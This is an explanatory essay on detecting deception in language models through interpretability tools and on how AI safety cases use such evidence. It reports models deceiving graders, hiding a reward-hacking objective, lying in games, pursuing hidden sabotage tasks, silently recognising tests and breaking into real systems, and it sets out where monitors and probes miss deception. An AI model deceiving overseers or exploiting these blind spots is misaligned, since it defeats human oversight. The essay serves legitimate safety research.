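An auditor could try to detect deception whenever it happens, rather than prove in advance that a model will never deceive anyone. This would be fairly easy if deception had a single internal signature, a pattern of activations that appears whenever the model deceives and at no other time. Researchers could learn the signature from known cases and look for it in new ones, without cataloguing anything else in the model. But if each kind of deception has its own signature, a detector must also recognise kinds that its designers never saw, and auditors face much the same problem as with a list of circuits.

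### Reasoning that models do not write down

Reading a model's chain of thought can reveal deception planned there, but recent models can do more of their reasoning internally. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and gives both results as reasons to monitor activations directly.

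After these two results, an auditor can no longer assume that a model would have to write down a plan complicated enough to be dangerous. Neither shows that a model is hiding anything, because solving a problem without written steps isn't concealment.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property such as deception. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes the activation vector h from one layer at one token and computes

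p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a direction in activation space, b is a constant, and w·h measures how far the activation h extends in that direction. Researchers read the result p, which lies between 0 and 1, as the probability that the response is deceptive.

To train the probe, researchers collect responses that they have labelled as deceptive (y = 1) or honest (y = 0), run them through the model and save the activations. They then adjust w and b to minimise the average of

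−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

which is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. The model itself doesn't change. Running the probe costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute h anyway.

Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gets 50% and a perfect probe gets 100%. To use the probe, an auditor also has to choose a threshold and flag every response that scores above it. The recall r is the share of deceptive responses that are flagged, and the false positive rate f is the share of honest responses that are flagged.

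A probe with an excellent AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. When a share π of all responses is deceptive,

share of alarms that are correct = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

In one of the tests discussed below, a probe caught 94% of lies and wrongly flagged 3% of honest replies. If half of all replies are lies, 97% of its alarms are correct. If only one in 1,000 is a lie, then in a million replies the probe catches 940 of the 1,000 lies but also flags 29,970 honest replies, so only 3% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

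The probe could still be a useful first filter. It would miss 60 lies, but a person or a more expensive monitor would have about 31,000 replies to check instead of a million.

### One direction or a hundred

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that separate deceptive from honest text in six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Four were Qwen 2.5 models, and two were versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and foreign policy. The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations at the last token.

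The probes did no better than chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter models, but they were 70–80% accurate on the larger Qwen models and more than 90% accurate on the larger DeepSeek model. This suggests that bigger models represent the difference more clearly, but the smaller ones were also worse at the task. A judge model classified 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. Boxo and colleagues filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, although the rest may still have differed in quality.

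They then tested whether the probes relied on a single direction. After training a probe, they removed its direction w from every activation:

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

They trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process until the probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the largest Qwen and DeepSeek models.

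These counts don't mean the models have 20 or 100 kinds of deception, because a single signature could last for several rounds. A probe rarely points along the line between the average honest activation and the average deceptive one, because it also has to avoid directions in which activations vary for other reasons. If it points 30 degrees away from that line, removing its direction leaves half of the separation for the next probe to detect. Some of the directions may also represent things that merely accompany an argument for a wrong answer, such as strained reasoning. Every deceptive argument in the study came from the same kind of instruction, so the experiment couldn't show whether different kinds of deception look different inside the model.

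The results show that the information is spread across more than one direction. This helps detection, because a probe can work without finding one particular direction, but it also means that removing a single direction would not stop a model from representing the difference.

#### Features labelled "deception"

An auditor might try to detect deception by searching a dictionary of features for entries about it and monitoring those. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *The Secret Agenda*, using a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to hidden parties. They gave each model an invented record of the first rounds and the role of secret leader of the Fascists. The other players then demanded to know the model's party, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

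In a Gemma model, most of the sparse autoencoder entries that seemed relevant stayed inactive during the lies, including those labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Only an entry for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. The researchers also turned more than 100 deception-related entries up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model continued to lie. Turning down an entry for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them, so the method could influence at least some behaviour.

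A likely reason is that automatic labels describe the text that activates an entry. An entry labelled "deception" may respond to deception as a topic, and a model can lie without representing that topic. But labelled entries don't always fail. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active when early versions of the model covered up wrongdoing on two occasions. An active deception feature may therefore be worth investigating, but an auditor can learn very little from an inactive one.

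DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, and the overall pattern of feature activity separated the cases where it made the trade from those where it refused. However, the features that differed most were about securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. The pattern may only show whether the model was about to trade, not whether it was deceiving anyone.

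### Why labelled examples are hard to get

Auditors worry most about strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To train and test a detector for it, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have such examples.

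One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum deceives predators by playing dead, but unlike a bluffing poker player, it doesn't reason about what others believe. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that developers have trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. The model has probably learned a response to the name rather than a plan to make Alice believe something false.

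A harder case is a model that summarises loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other countries more critically, which the monitor didn't detect. It might have been concealing the bias deliberately or have acquired a habit of writing that way. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

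Role-play creates another ambiguity. Models rarely deceive people spontaneously, so researchers often put them in fictional situations where deception gives them an advantage. A model that lies in one of these situations may intend to mislead someone, or it may just be playing the character the prompt describes. The lies in *The Secret Agenda* are ambiguous in this way, because lying about your party is a normal move in that kind of game.

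Prompts can also change what a model believes, so when a model contradicts an answer it gave in another conversation, researchers might record a change of belief as a lie.

A detector could therefore score perfectly on reflexive falsehoods and role-play but miss strategic deception, and its test results would not reveal the failure. Black-box methods have the same problem, since researchers also need labelled lies to check whether asking a model "did you just lie?" works. Smith and colleagues discuss several ways around this, such as taking labels from the chain of thought, training model organisms and collecting cases from real use. They consider these helpful but probably not sufficient. Labels from the chain of thought will also become harder to obtain if models write down less of their reasoning.

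### Training on many kinds of falsehood

Another way around the labelling problem is to detect false statements without trying to establish intent. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. They accept three kinds of evidence about what a model believes:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the belief, such as the output of a tool.
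- The model states the belief once researchers remove a pressure to deny it.
- The model must have learned the belief to do well in training.

The labels in their training set depend mainly on the conversation itself, so that the same label is valid for every competent model. The set contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, the largest such collection so far. The researchers made about three quarters of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply to an existing conversation. Others come from games of deception or show an assistant misreporting what a tool returned. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

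They compared simple probes with more elaborate ones. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

#### Results on sabotage

The main tests used AI agents working on computer tasks. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to pursue a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They then compared the probe's scores when the agent's answer was "Yes" and when it was "No".

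On SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%. The best text monitor, a language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 97.7%. On BashArena, a similar test, the scores were 98.0% and 97.6%. The differences are small, but the probes take orders of magnitude less compute to run.

These tests were easier than a real audit in some ways. The agents were explicitly told to pursue the side tasks, so they may again have been role-playing. On BashArena, the researchers asked about "a hidden side task" because more general questions caused false alarms in long runs, but a real auditor might not know what to ask about. The main comparison omitted some commercial monitors, such as Claude Opus 5.5, because they blocked too many requests.

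#### Results on unfamiliar lies

A more demanding test used two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Researchers had trained only one of them to have the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other's was true. The transcripts were structurally identical, so a text monitor had no basis for telling them apart. The axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, a recall of 94% and a false positive rate of 3%. Cooney and colleagues had previously found probes ineffective in this setting.

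Training a model to have a goal also makes it unusually familiar with that goal, so the probe might have detected this familiarity rather than the lie. But the probes also detected lies that widely used open-weight models told about politically sensitive topics under pressure. This makes the finding more convincing, because nobody had trained those models to lie for the study.

This is good evidence that a detector can recognise some kinds of deception it never saw in training. It doesn't show whether deception has one signature or many, because a probe trained on 28 sources could have learned either one shared pattern or enough separate patterns to cover the new cases. Results on SHADE-Arena improved as Hollinsworth and colleagues added training data, which fits both explanations.

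The added questions also make detection easier. Sabotage, a hidden goal and a false report may look quite different inside a model, but all three can lead to a false denial when someone asks the model directly what it did. The detector then needs only a signature of false denials, provided that the model still represents what it did at the time it answers.

This works only if the model recognises that it has done something to deny. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't try to detect statements that are misleading but true, such as "Nine tests passed" when a tenth test failed. A follow-up question could lead the model to lie about that omission, but only if it represents the report as misleading. If its deception came from harmless steps, as in Soares's story, it might sincerely say that it had deceived nobody, and a probe for knowing falsehoods would miss the deception.

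### Natural language autoencoders

A probe can answer only the question its designers trained it on. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may learn more from a method that describes the contents of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models to do this:

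1. Take an activation vector h from a middle or late layer of the model under study.
2. Insert h in place of one token in the prompt of a second model, the verbalizer, which writes a description of less than 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to a third model, the reconstructor, which converts it back into a vector ĥ.
4. Measure the error ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

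The method resembles a sparse autoencoder but produces text instead of a list of active features. The autoencoder's dictionary has a fixed number of entries, while a verbalizer can combine words to describe something nobody has named before.

The error does not measure whether the text is readable, so the two models could develop a private code, and some early runs did end in garbled text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start from copies of the model under study and first train both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This first step alone accounts for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the full training raises the figure to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French causes only a small loss, so most of the information seems to be in their ordinary meaning.

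#### Use in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the model answered, and suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found examples of this.

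In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Deception appeared in descriptions of its activations only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the conflict and hadn't planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence each other, confirmed that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool.

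The descriptions were more concerning in a later audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line stating that it had not. The descriptions suggested that it intended the line to mislead whoever graded the work, although it never stated this intention in its output.

#### Awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript in a set and looked for any mention of being tested in the tokens' descriptions. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such mentions in more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged two transcripts (4%) from real programming sessions, both about designing evaluations.

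Nobody can check directly whether a model "believes" it is being tested, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. When they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, the measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried. It also rose when they added a direction associated with testing and fell when they subtracted it. But the measure can miss a good deal. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned the test in writing more often than the descriptions did.

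#### Errors and costs

Verbalizers often make things up. Given text about Korean historical records, one named a source that the text doesn't mention. The general theme of their output is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across several neighbouring tokens. Researchers measured these errors using claims about the text, which they can check. Claims about what a model intends are harder to check and matter more to an auditor. A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it might infer a plausible motive that the activation doesn't contain.

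Editing a description partly tests it. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. At least some of the descriptions' content therefore affects behaviour.

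The method also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs. Describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would produce up to 5 million tokens of text. An auditor can use the method on selected passages, but a company couldn't use it to monitor everything its model does.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), is much cheaper to run. It converts an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. To build it, researchers measure how a small change to the activation h at layer ℓ and token t would affect the final layer at the same token or a later one, t′. The averages of these effects form a matrix:

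J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers many pairs of tokens in 1,000 ordinary prompts. Applying the lens then takes one step:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into logits, "norm" rescales the vector, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and so assumes that every layer uses the same format as the final layer. Averaging over many prompts helps separate the model's general tendency to express a concept from how it uses that concept in one particular text.

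Words related to leverage, manipulation and panic appeared in the readouts during some safety tests, even when the model didn't write about them. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared when the model seemed to recognise a test. Removing the representations of these words sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the test had not revealed. An auditor may find this more useful than just knowing that a model is aware of being tested.

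The lens captures only part of what a model represents. Each entry corresponds to a single token, so the lens can miss a concept that takes several words to express. Its readouts are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a version that groups similar activations, computes a separate matrix for each group and largely discards the groups that produce poor readouts. It detected the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

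A more basic limit is that most of a model's computation happens outside the representations that the lens can read. Anthropic found that when researchers suppressed these representations, a model could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but lost more complex abilities. The lens may therefore be better at revealing deception that the model reasons about than deception that has become automatic, like the wrong answers to Alice.

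### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, created the best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden motive. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The training began with invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate and an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

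In the original exercise, three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. Later attempts with AI agents succeeded only when the agents had access to the training data or to a sparse autoencoder trained on it. A company auditing its own model may have such data, but an outside auditor often won't.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test with an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models, not just that it put chocolate in recipes. Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any condition. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its odd preferences, and the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations then mentioned known reward model biases.

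The autoencoder did not help when the agent could search just the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, because the agent usually found them almost immediately. It also did not significantly increase the number of biases that agents found. The choice of layer mattered too, since an autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favours tools that provide it. The Jacobian lens gave similar clues, and its readouts for a model of this kind included the words "reward" and "bias".

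These results are more encouraging for white-box tools than AuditBench's, although sparse autoencoders helped little in either. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) recommends WorkspaceBench for evaluating methods like the Jacobian lens. WorkspaceBench tests how well these methods read a model's internal content, but not whether an auditor can use them to find a hidden flaw.

#### Implanted and natural flaws

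Model organisms may be unusually easy targets for methods that describe a model's internals in words. The model with the hidden objective was trained on documents describing its biases, so it had probably learned a verbal concept that a verbalizer could reproduce. A model may have no such concept for a flaw that develops because training happens to reward it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model cannot put some of its internal information, such as the trigger for a backdoor, into words.

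Researchers also know what they implanted, so they can measure whether an audit succeeded. When flaws arise naturally, nobody knows how many an audit missed. The Russian answers are an encouraging exception because the flaw arose by accident and the researchers confirmed its cause in the training data. However, they already knew where to look because the model had behaved oddly. Finding a disposition that hasn't yet affected behaviour would be much harder.

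### Which methods depend on compositionality

These methods all depend on something recurring across cases, which is a limited form of mechanism reuse. None of them requires near-decomposability, because none predicts the whole model's behaviour by adding up its parts.

| Method | What has to recur | What an auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled features | The same dictionary entry whenever the model deceives | Lies that don't involve that entry |
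| Probe | A pattern that known and unfamiliar kinds of deception share | Kinds of deception with patterns of their own |
| Jacobian lens | A common format for concepts across many contexts | Reflexes, and content in other formats |
| Natural language autoencoder | A relationship between activations and words that holds in unfamiliar cases | Content that the verbalizer can't put into words |

The best evidence of such reuse concerns the format that the Jacobian lens reads. Anthropic found that when a model represents "France" in this format, it can use the same representation to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. If the model stored the concept differently for each task, an average over 1,000 prompts would probably produce little that anyone could read.

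There is evidence that probes can detect some kinds of lies they weren't trained on. A probe requires less reuse within the model than a catalogue does, because the mechanisms behind different lies can differ completely as long as they leave a similar trace. A probe could even work without any shared pattern if its training data happened to cover every kind of deception that matters, but an auditor couldn't know whether it did.

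Methods that read a model's state also partly avoid the problem of safe parts that form an unsafe whole. They examine the combined result of many parts, so a readout might mention misleading the reader even if no single part has that function. They don't explain how the model arrived at that state. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes training a similar system to describe what happens between two layers, but this work is at an early stage.

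The lack of a full account of the model matters most when a detector finds nothing. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that white-box methods have problems as fundamental as those of black-box testing, but that people tend to hold only black-box testing to a strict standard. If a probe detects no deception, the model might be honest, it might deceive in an unfamiliar way, or the test might never have given it a reason to lie. An auditor can better tell the first two apart by combining methods that fail for different reasons. The third remains possible, because a detector that reads activations can respond only to what the model does on the prompts it receives.

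## What a safety case can claim under each answer

When tests and detectors find nothing wrong with a model, its developer must still decide whether to release it. Some developers now justify this decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers have since applied them to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. What interpretability can add to a safety case depends on what the developer wants to claim, and some claims rely much more than others on the model reusing its parts.

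### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals". The developer argues for it by breaking it into smaller claims, until each is specific enough to support with evidence such as test results. A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in this argument, for instance that the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. The developer has to answer each defeater or accept the doubt that remains.

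Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit example in 2025, in which Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme effectively. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. To cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, an AI needs two abilities: stealth on a par with the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people are using or testing it.
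2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. It therefore can't cause severe harm in this way.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and DeepMind supported the second with behavioural tests. The argument doesn't depend on the model's goals, so DeepMind didn't have to look inside the model for them. DeepMind also didn't have to examine every way the model might do harm, as long as all of them require the same two abilities.

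*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who worked on the case for about a day a week over three months. Their most important defeater concerns the first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its faulty code caused 45 minutes of unintended trading. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary checks without any stealth. A misaligned model with similar access might make such a change deliberately.

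CrowdStrike is a better counter-example than Knight Capital. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was less than that, but the reviewers cite an estimate that CrowdStrike caused at least $2 billion of damage in Britain alone.

The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It was unclear to them whether DeepMind had used the case to make a real decision. They pointed out that situational awareness makes a model more useful. DeepMind will therefore keep trying to build this ability, even though the case relies on the model lacking it. The case should state which observations would make it invalid.

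### Three claims about a flaw

An auditor could use interpretability to support three different claims:

- "This flaw is present."
- "This suspected flaw is absent."
- "No serious flaw is present."

An auditor needs only one verified example to show that a flaw is present, however much of the model remains unexamined. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes such an example. In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from a grader, but didn't write this reasoning down. A finding like this can serve as a defeater in a safety case. But it applies only to the version examined, and Anthropic says nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model.

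To show that a suspected flaw is absent, the auditor has to check every mechanism that could produce it, including backups. Even if a developer retrains a model to remove a backdoor and confirms that the neurons involved no longer respond to the trigger, other neurons could still produce the same behaviour. The developer can limit the claim to certain inputs so that there is less to check.

To show that no serious flaw is present, the auditor has to cover everything in the model that could be dangerous. The chance of detecting a flaw is

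d = c × s

where c is the chance that the flaw lies in the part of the model the auditor has covered, and s is the chance that the auditor recognises it there. An auditor who recognises every flaw but has covered only a tenth of the places where one might be has a detection rate of 10%. If nobody knows c, nobody knows d either, however good the tools are.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it searched its records for cybersecurity tests in which Claude models had broken into real systems. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, then discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The first three findings were still correct, but it would have been wrong to conclude that there were no others.

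Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better coverage, but a search that misses half of all incidents on average would still find all four of these one time in 16. Anthropic could at least count its transcripts, whereas nobody has a similar count of the potentially dangerous mechanisms in a model.

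DeepMind's case avoids the need for coverage by identifying a bottleneck, something that every route to severe harm must pass through. If models reuse their parts, interpretability might provide bottlenecks too. An auditor could then monitor one primitive that every kind of deception requires. That primitive would have to be rare in harmless behaviour, which rules out primitives such as estimating what a reader already knows.

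### Interpretability in Anthropic's risk reports

In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical future model, and one of them relied on mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability plays a much smaller part in the safety cases the company has since written for real models. The talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes a pilot version. An internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each reviewed the pilot. They disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low.

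Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) separately assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. For the first question, Anthropic used an alignment audit, trial use within the company, checks on training, experience with earlier models and tests of covert abilities.

Anthropic uses interpretability mainly as extra support. It considers the possibility that a misaligned model decides it must not get caught and so behaves well for many months. Anthropic thinks this is very unlikely for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, chiefly because their ability to act covertly is limited, and says it is "further reassured" by a limited amount of white-box investigation. Good behaviour is almost no evidence against this kind of misalignment, so internal evidence would be especially valuable.

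#### Checking the behavioural tests

Interpretability has been more useful for checking whether behavioural tests are trustworthy. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on Opus 4.6. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model might have behaved differently when it recognised a test. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and was more confident in this because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

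According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, interpretability tools indicated that in about 29% of transcripts Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but didn't write this. Because the finding is that something is present, it doesn't require examining the rest of the model. It weakens the behavioural evidence, but it doesn't show that the model would have behaved worse if it hadn't suspected a test.

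#### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. It defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would object to it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic says that such understanding might require interpretability tools that don't exist yet.

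One of its central claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". "Pervasive" means that the misalignment occurs across a broad range of inputs, so that training or testing would probably reveal it. Anthropic supports the claim with four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment on this evidence |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
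| Experience with training processes designed to produce misalignment | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes used for these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Internal evidence is not listed separately, so it counts only through other evidence, such as the alignment assessment. Mowshowitz is somewhat reassured by the results of natural language autoencoders, but only on the narrower question of whether awareness of being tested has hidden the models' covert abilities.

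Anthropic treats a backdoor that responds to a rare trigger as "context-dependent" rather than pervasive misalignment, and claims with less confidence that the expected harm from such cases is low. Its more confident claim is about pervasive misalignment, which behavioural tests are best at finding. Mowshowitz objects that the relevant context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, which could cover most of its real use.

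Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). METR published its assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

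METR's agreement is weaker support than it may seem. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the reasoning but not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

### What a clean audit adds

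Neel Nanda argued in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that nobody should expect interpretability to provide highly reliable evidence that a very capable model isn't deceptive. Its tools make errors and leave part of the model unexplained, and deception could be in that part. Nanda still considered the field useful, because a second imperfect method can catch some of what the first misses.

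How much an audit of a model's internals adds to behavioural tests depends on whether the two methods miss the same flaws. Suppose that, before testing, an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. Behavioural tests detect 80% of such flaws, the internal audit detects 50%, and, for simplicity, neither raises false alarms.

Of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the flaw. The tests would catch 80 of these, so 920 models would pass, including 20 with the flaw. The chance that a model that passes has the flaw is therefore 20/920, or 2.2%. If the audit's misses are independent of the tests' misses, the audit catches half of the remaining 20, which leaves 10 flawed models among 910, or 1.1%. If the misses coincide, the audit catches only flaws that the tests had already found, and the chance stays at 2.2%.

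As a formula,

chance of a flaw after two clean results = πmq / (πmq + 1 − π)

where π is the chance before testing, m is the share of flaws that the tests miss, and q is the share of *those* flaws that the audit misses as well. The audit's overall detection rate doesn't appear in the formula, so an audit with a low rate can be worth more than one with a high rate:

| Audit of the model's internals | Share of the tests' misses it catches | Chance of a flaw after two clean results |
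|---|---|---|
| Detects 50% of all flaws, and its misses coincide with the tests' | 0% | 2.2% |
| Detects 50% of all flaws, and its misses are independent | 50% | 1.1% |
| Detects 15% of all flaws, every one of which the tests miss | 75% | 0.55% |

White-box tools may be worth using even if they perform worse on average, because they may find flaws that black-box tools miss. In AuditBench, the best black-box tool did better on average than the white-box tools, but the averages don't show whether the white-box tools found different flaws. Comparing the model's weights with those of an earlier version may be less likely than a probe to miss the same flaws as the tests, because the comparison doesn't depend on the test prompts.

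The hardest number to obtain is q. Anthropic argued in its April update that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned, notes that the update relies on a quantity similar to q. Researchers can measure detection rates on model organisms, but natural flaws may be harder to find. If the audit catches only 10% of the natural flaws that the tests miss, the chance of a flaw is 18/918, or 2.0%, so the audit adds very little.

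Whether a success rate measured on model organisms applies to natural flaws depends partly on shared mechanisms. Success with implanted deception is evidence about natural deception, and vice versa, if both rely on the same internal parts, but it may not be if each has its own mechanism.

The same arithmetic applies to the August Risk Report. Anthropic's conclusion of "very unlikely" is stronger than any of the four judgements that support it. That is reasonable if the judgements are largely independent, because four independent pieces of evidence that each halve the odds of misalignment reduce them to a sixteenth. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if the models had strong covert abilities. A model with such abilities might have looked harmless in the alignment assessment, and similar models might have looked harmless in earlier use. Both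 pieces of evidence would then be misleading for the same reason.

Interpretability could help most by testing that shared assumption. For example, auditors could look for covert reasoning that models don't write down. Finding any would be a serious defeater, but a search that found none would be less informative, because its value would again depend on how much the auditors had covered.

### Criticism from safety engineering

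Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the practice behind it. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers tend to write theirs once the model is finished, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Passengers can trust an aircraft engine because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and testing is only part of that process. Without safety work throughout development, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

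The comparison with engines is limited because an engineer chooses an engine's parts and knows what each is for. An AI developer chooses the data and the training method, and the network's parts emerge from training. The developer can explain why the training shouldn't produce a deceptive model, but someone still has to check whether the trained model is deceptive.

Anthropic's April update does include some evidence from development. Before training, the company looked for tasks that might reward the model for seeking power, and found none that seemed likely to. It also acknowledged that its general checks had not caught every problematic task in time. Interpretability could add evidence by comparing versions of a model during training, while the developer can still change the training.

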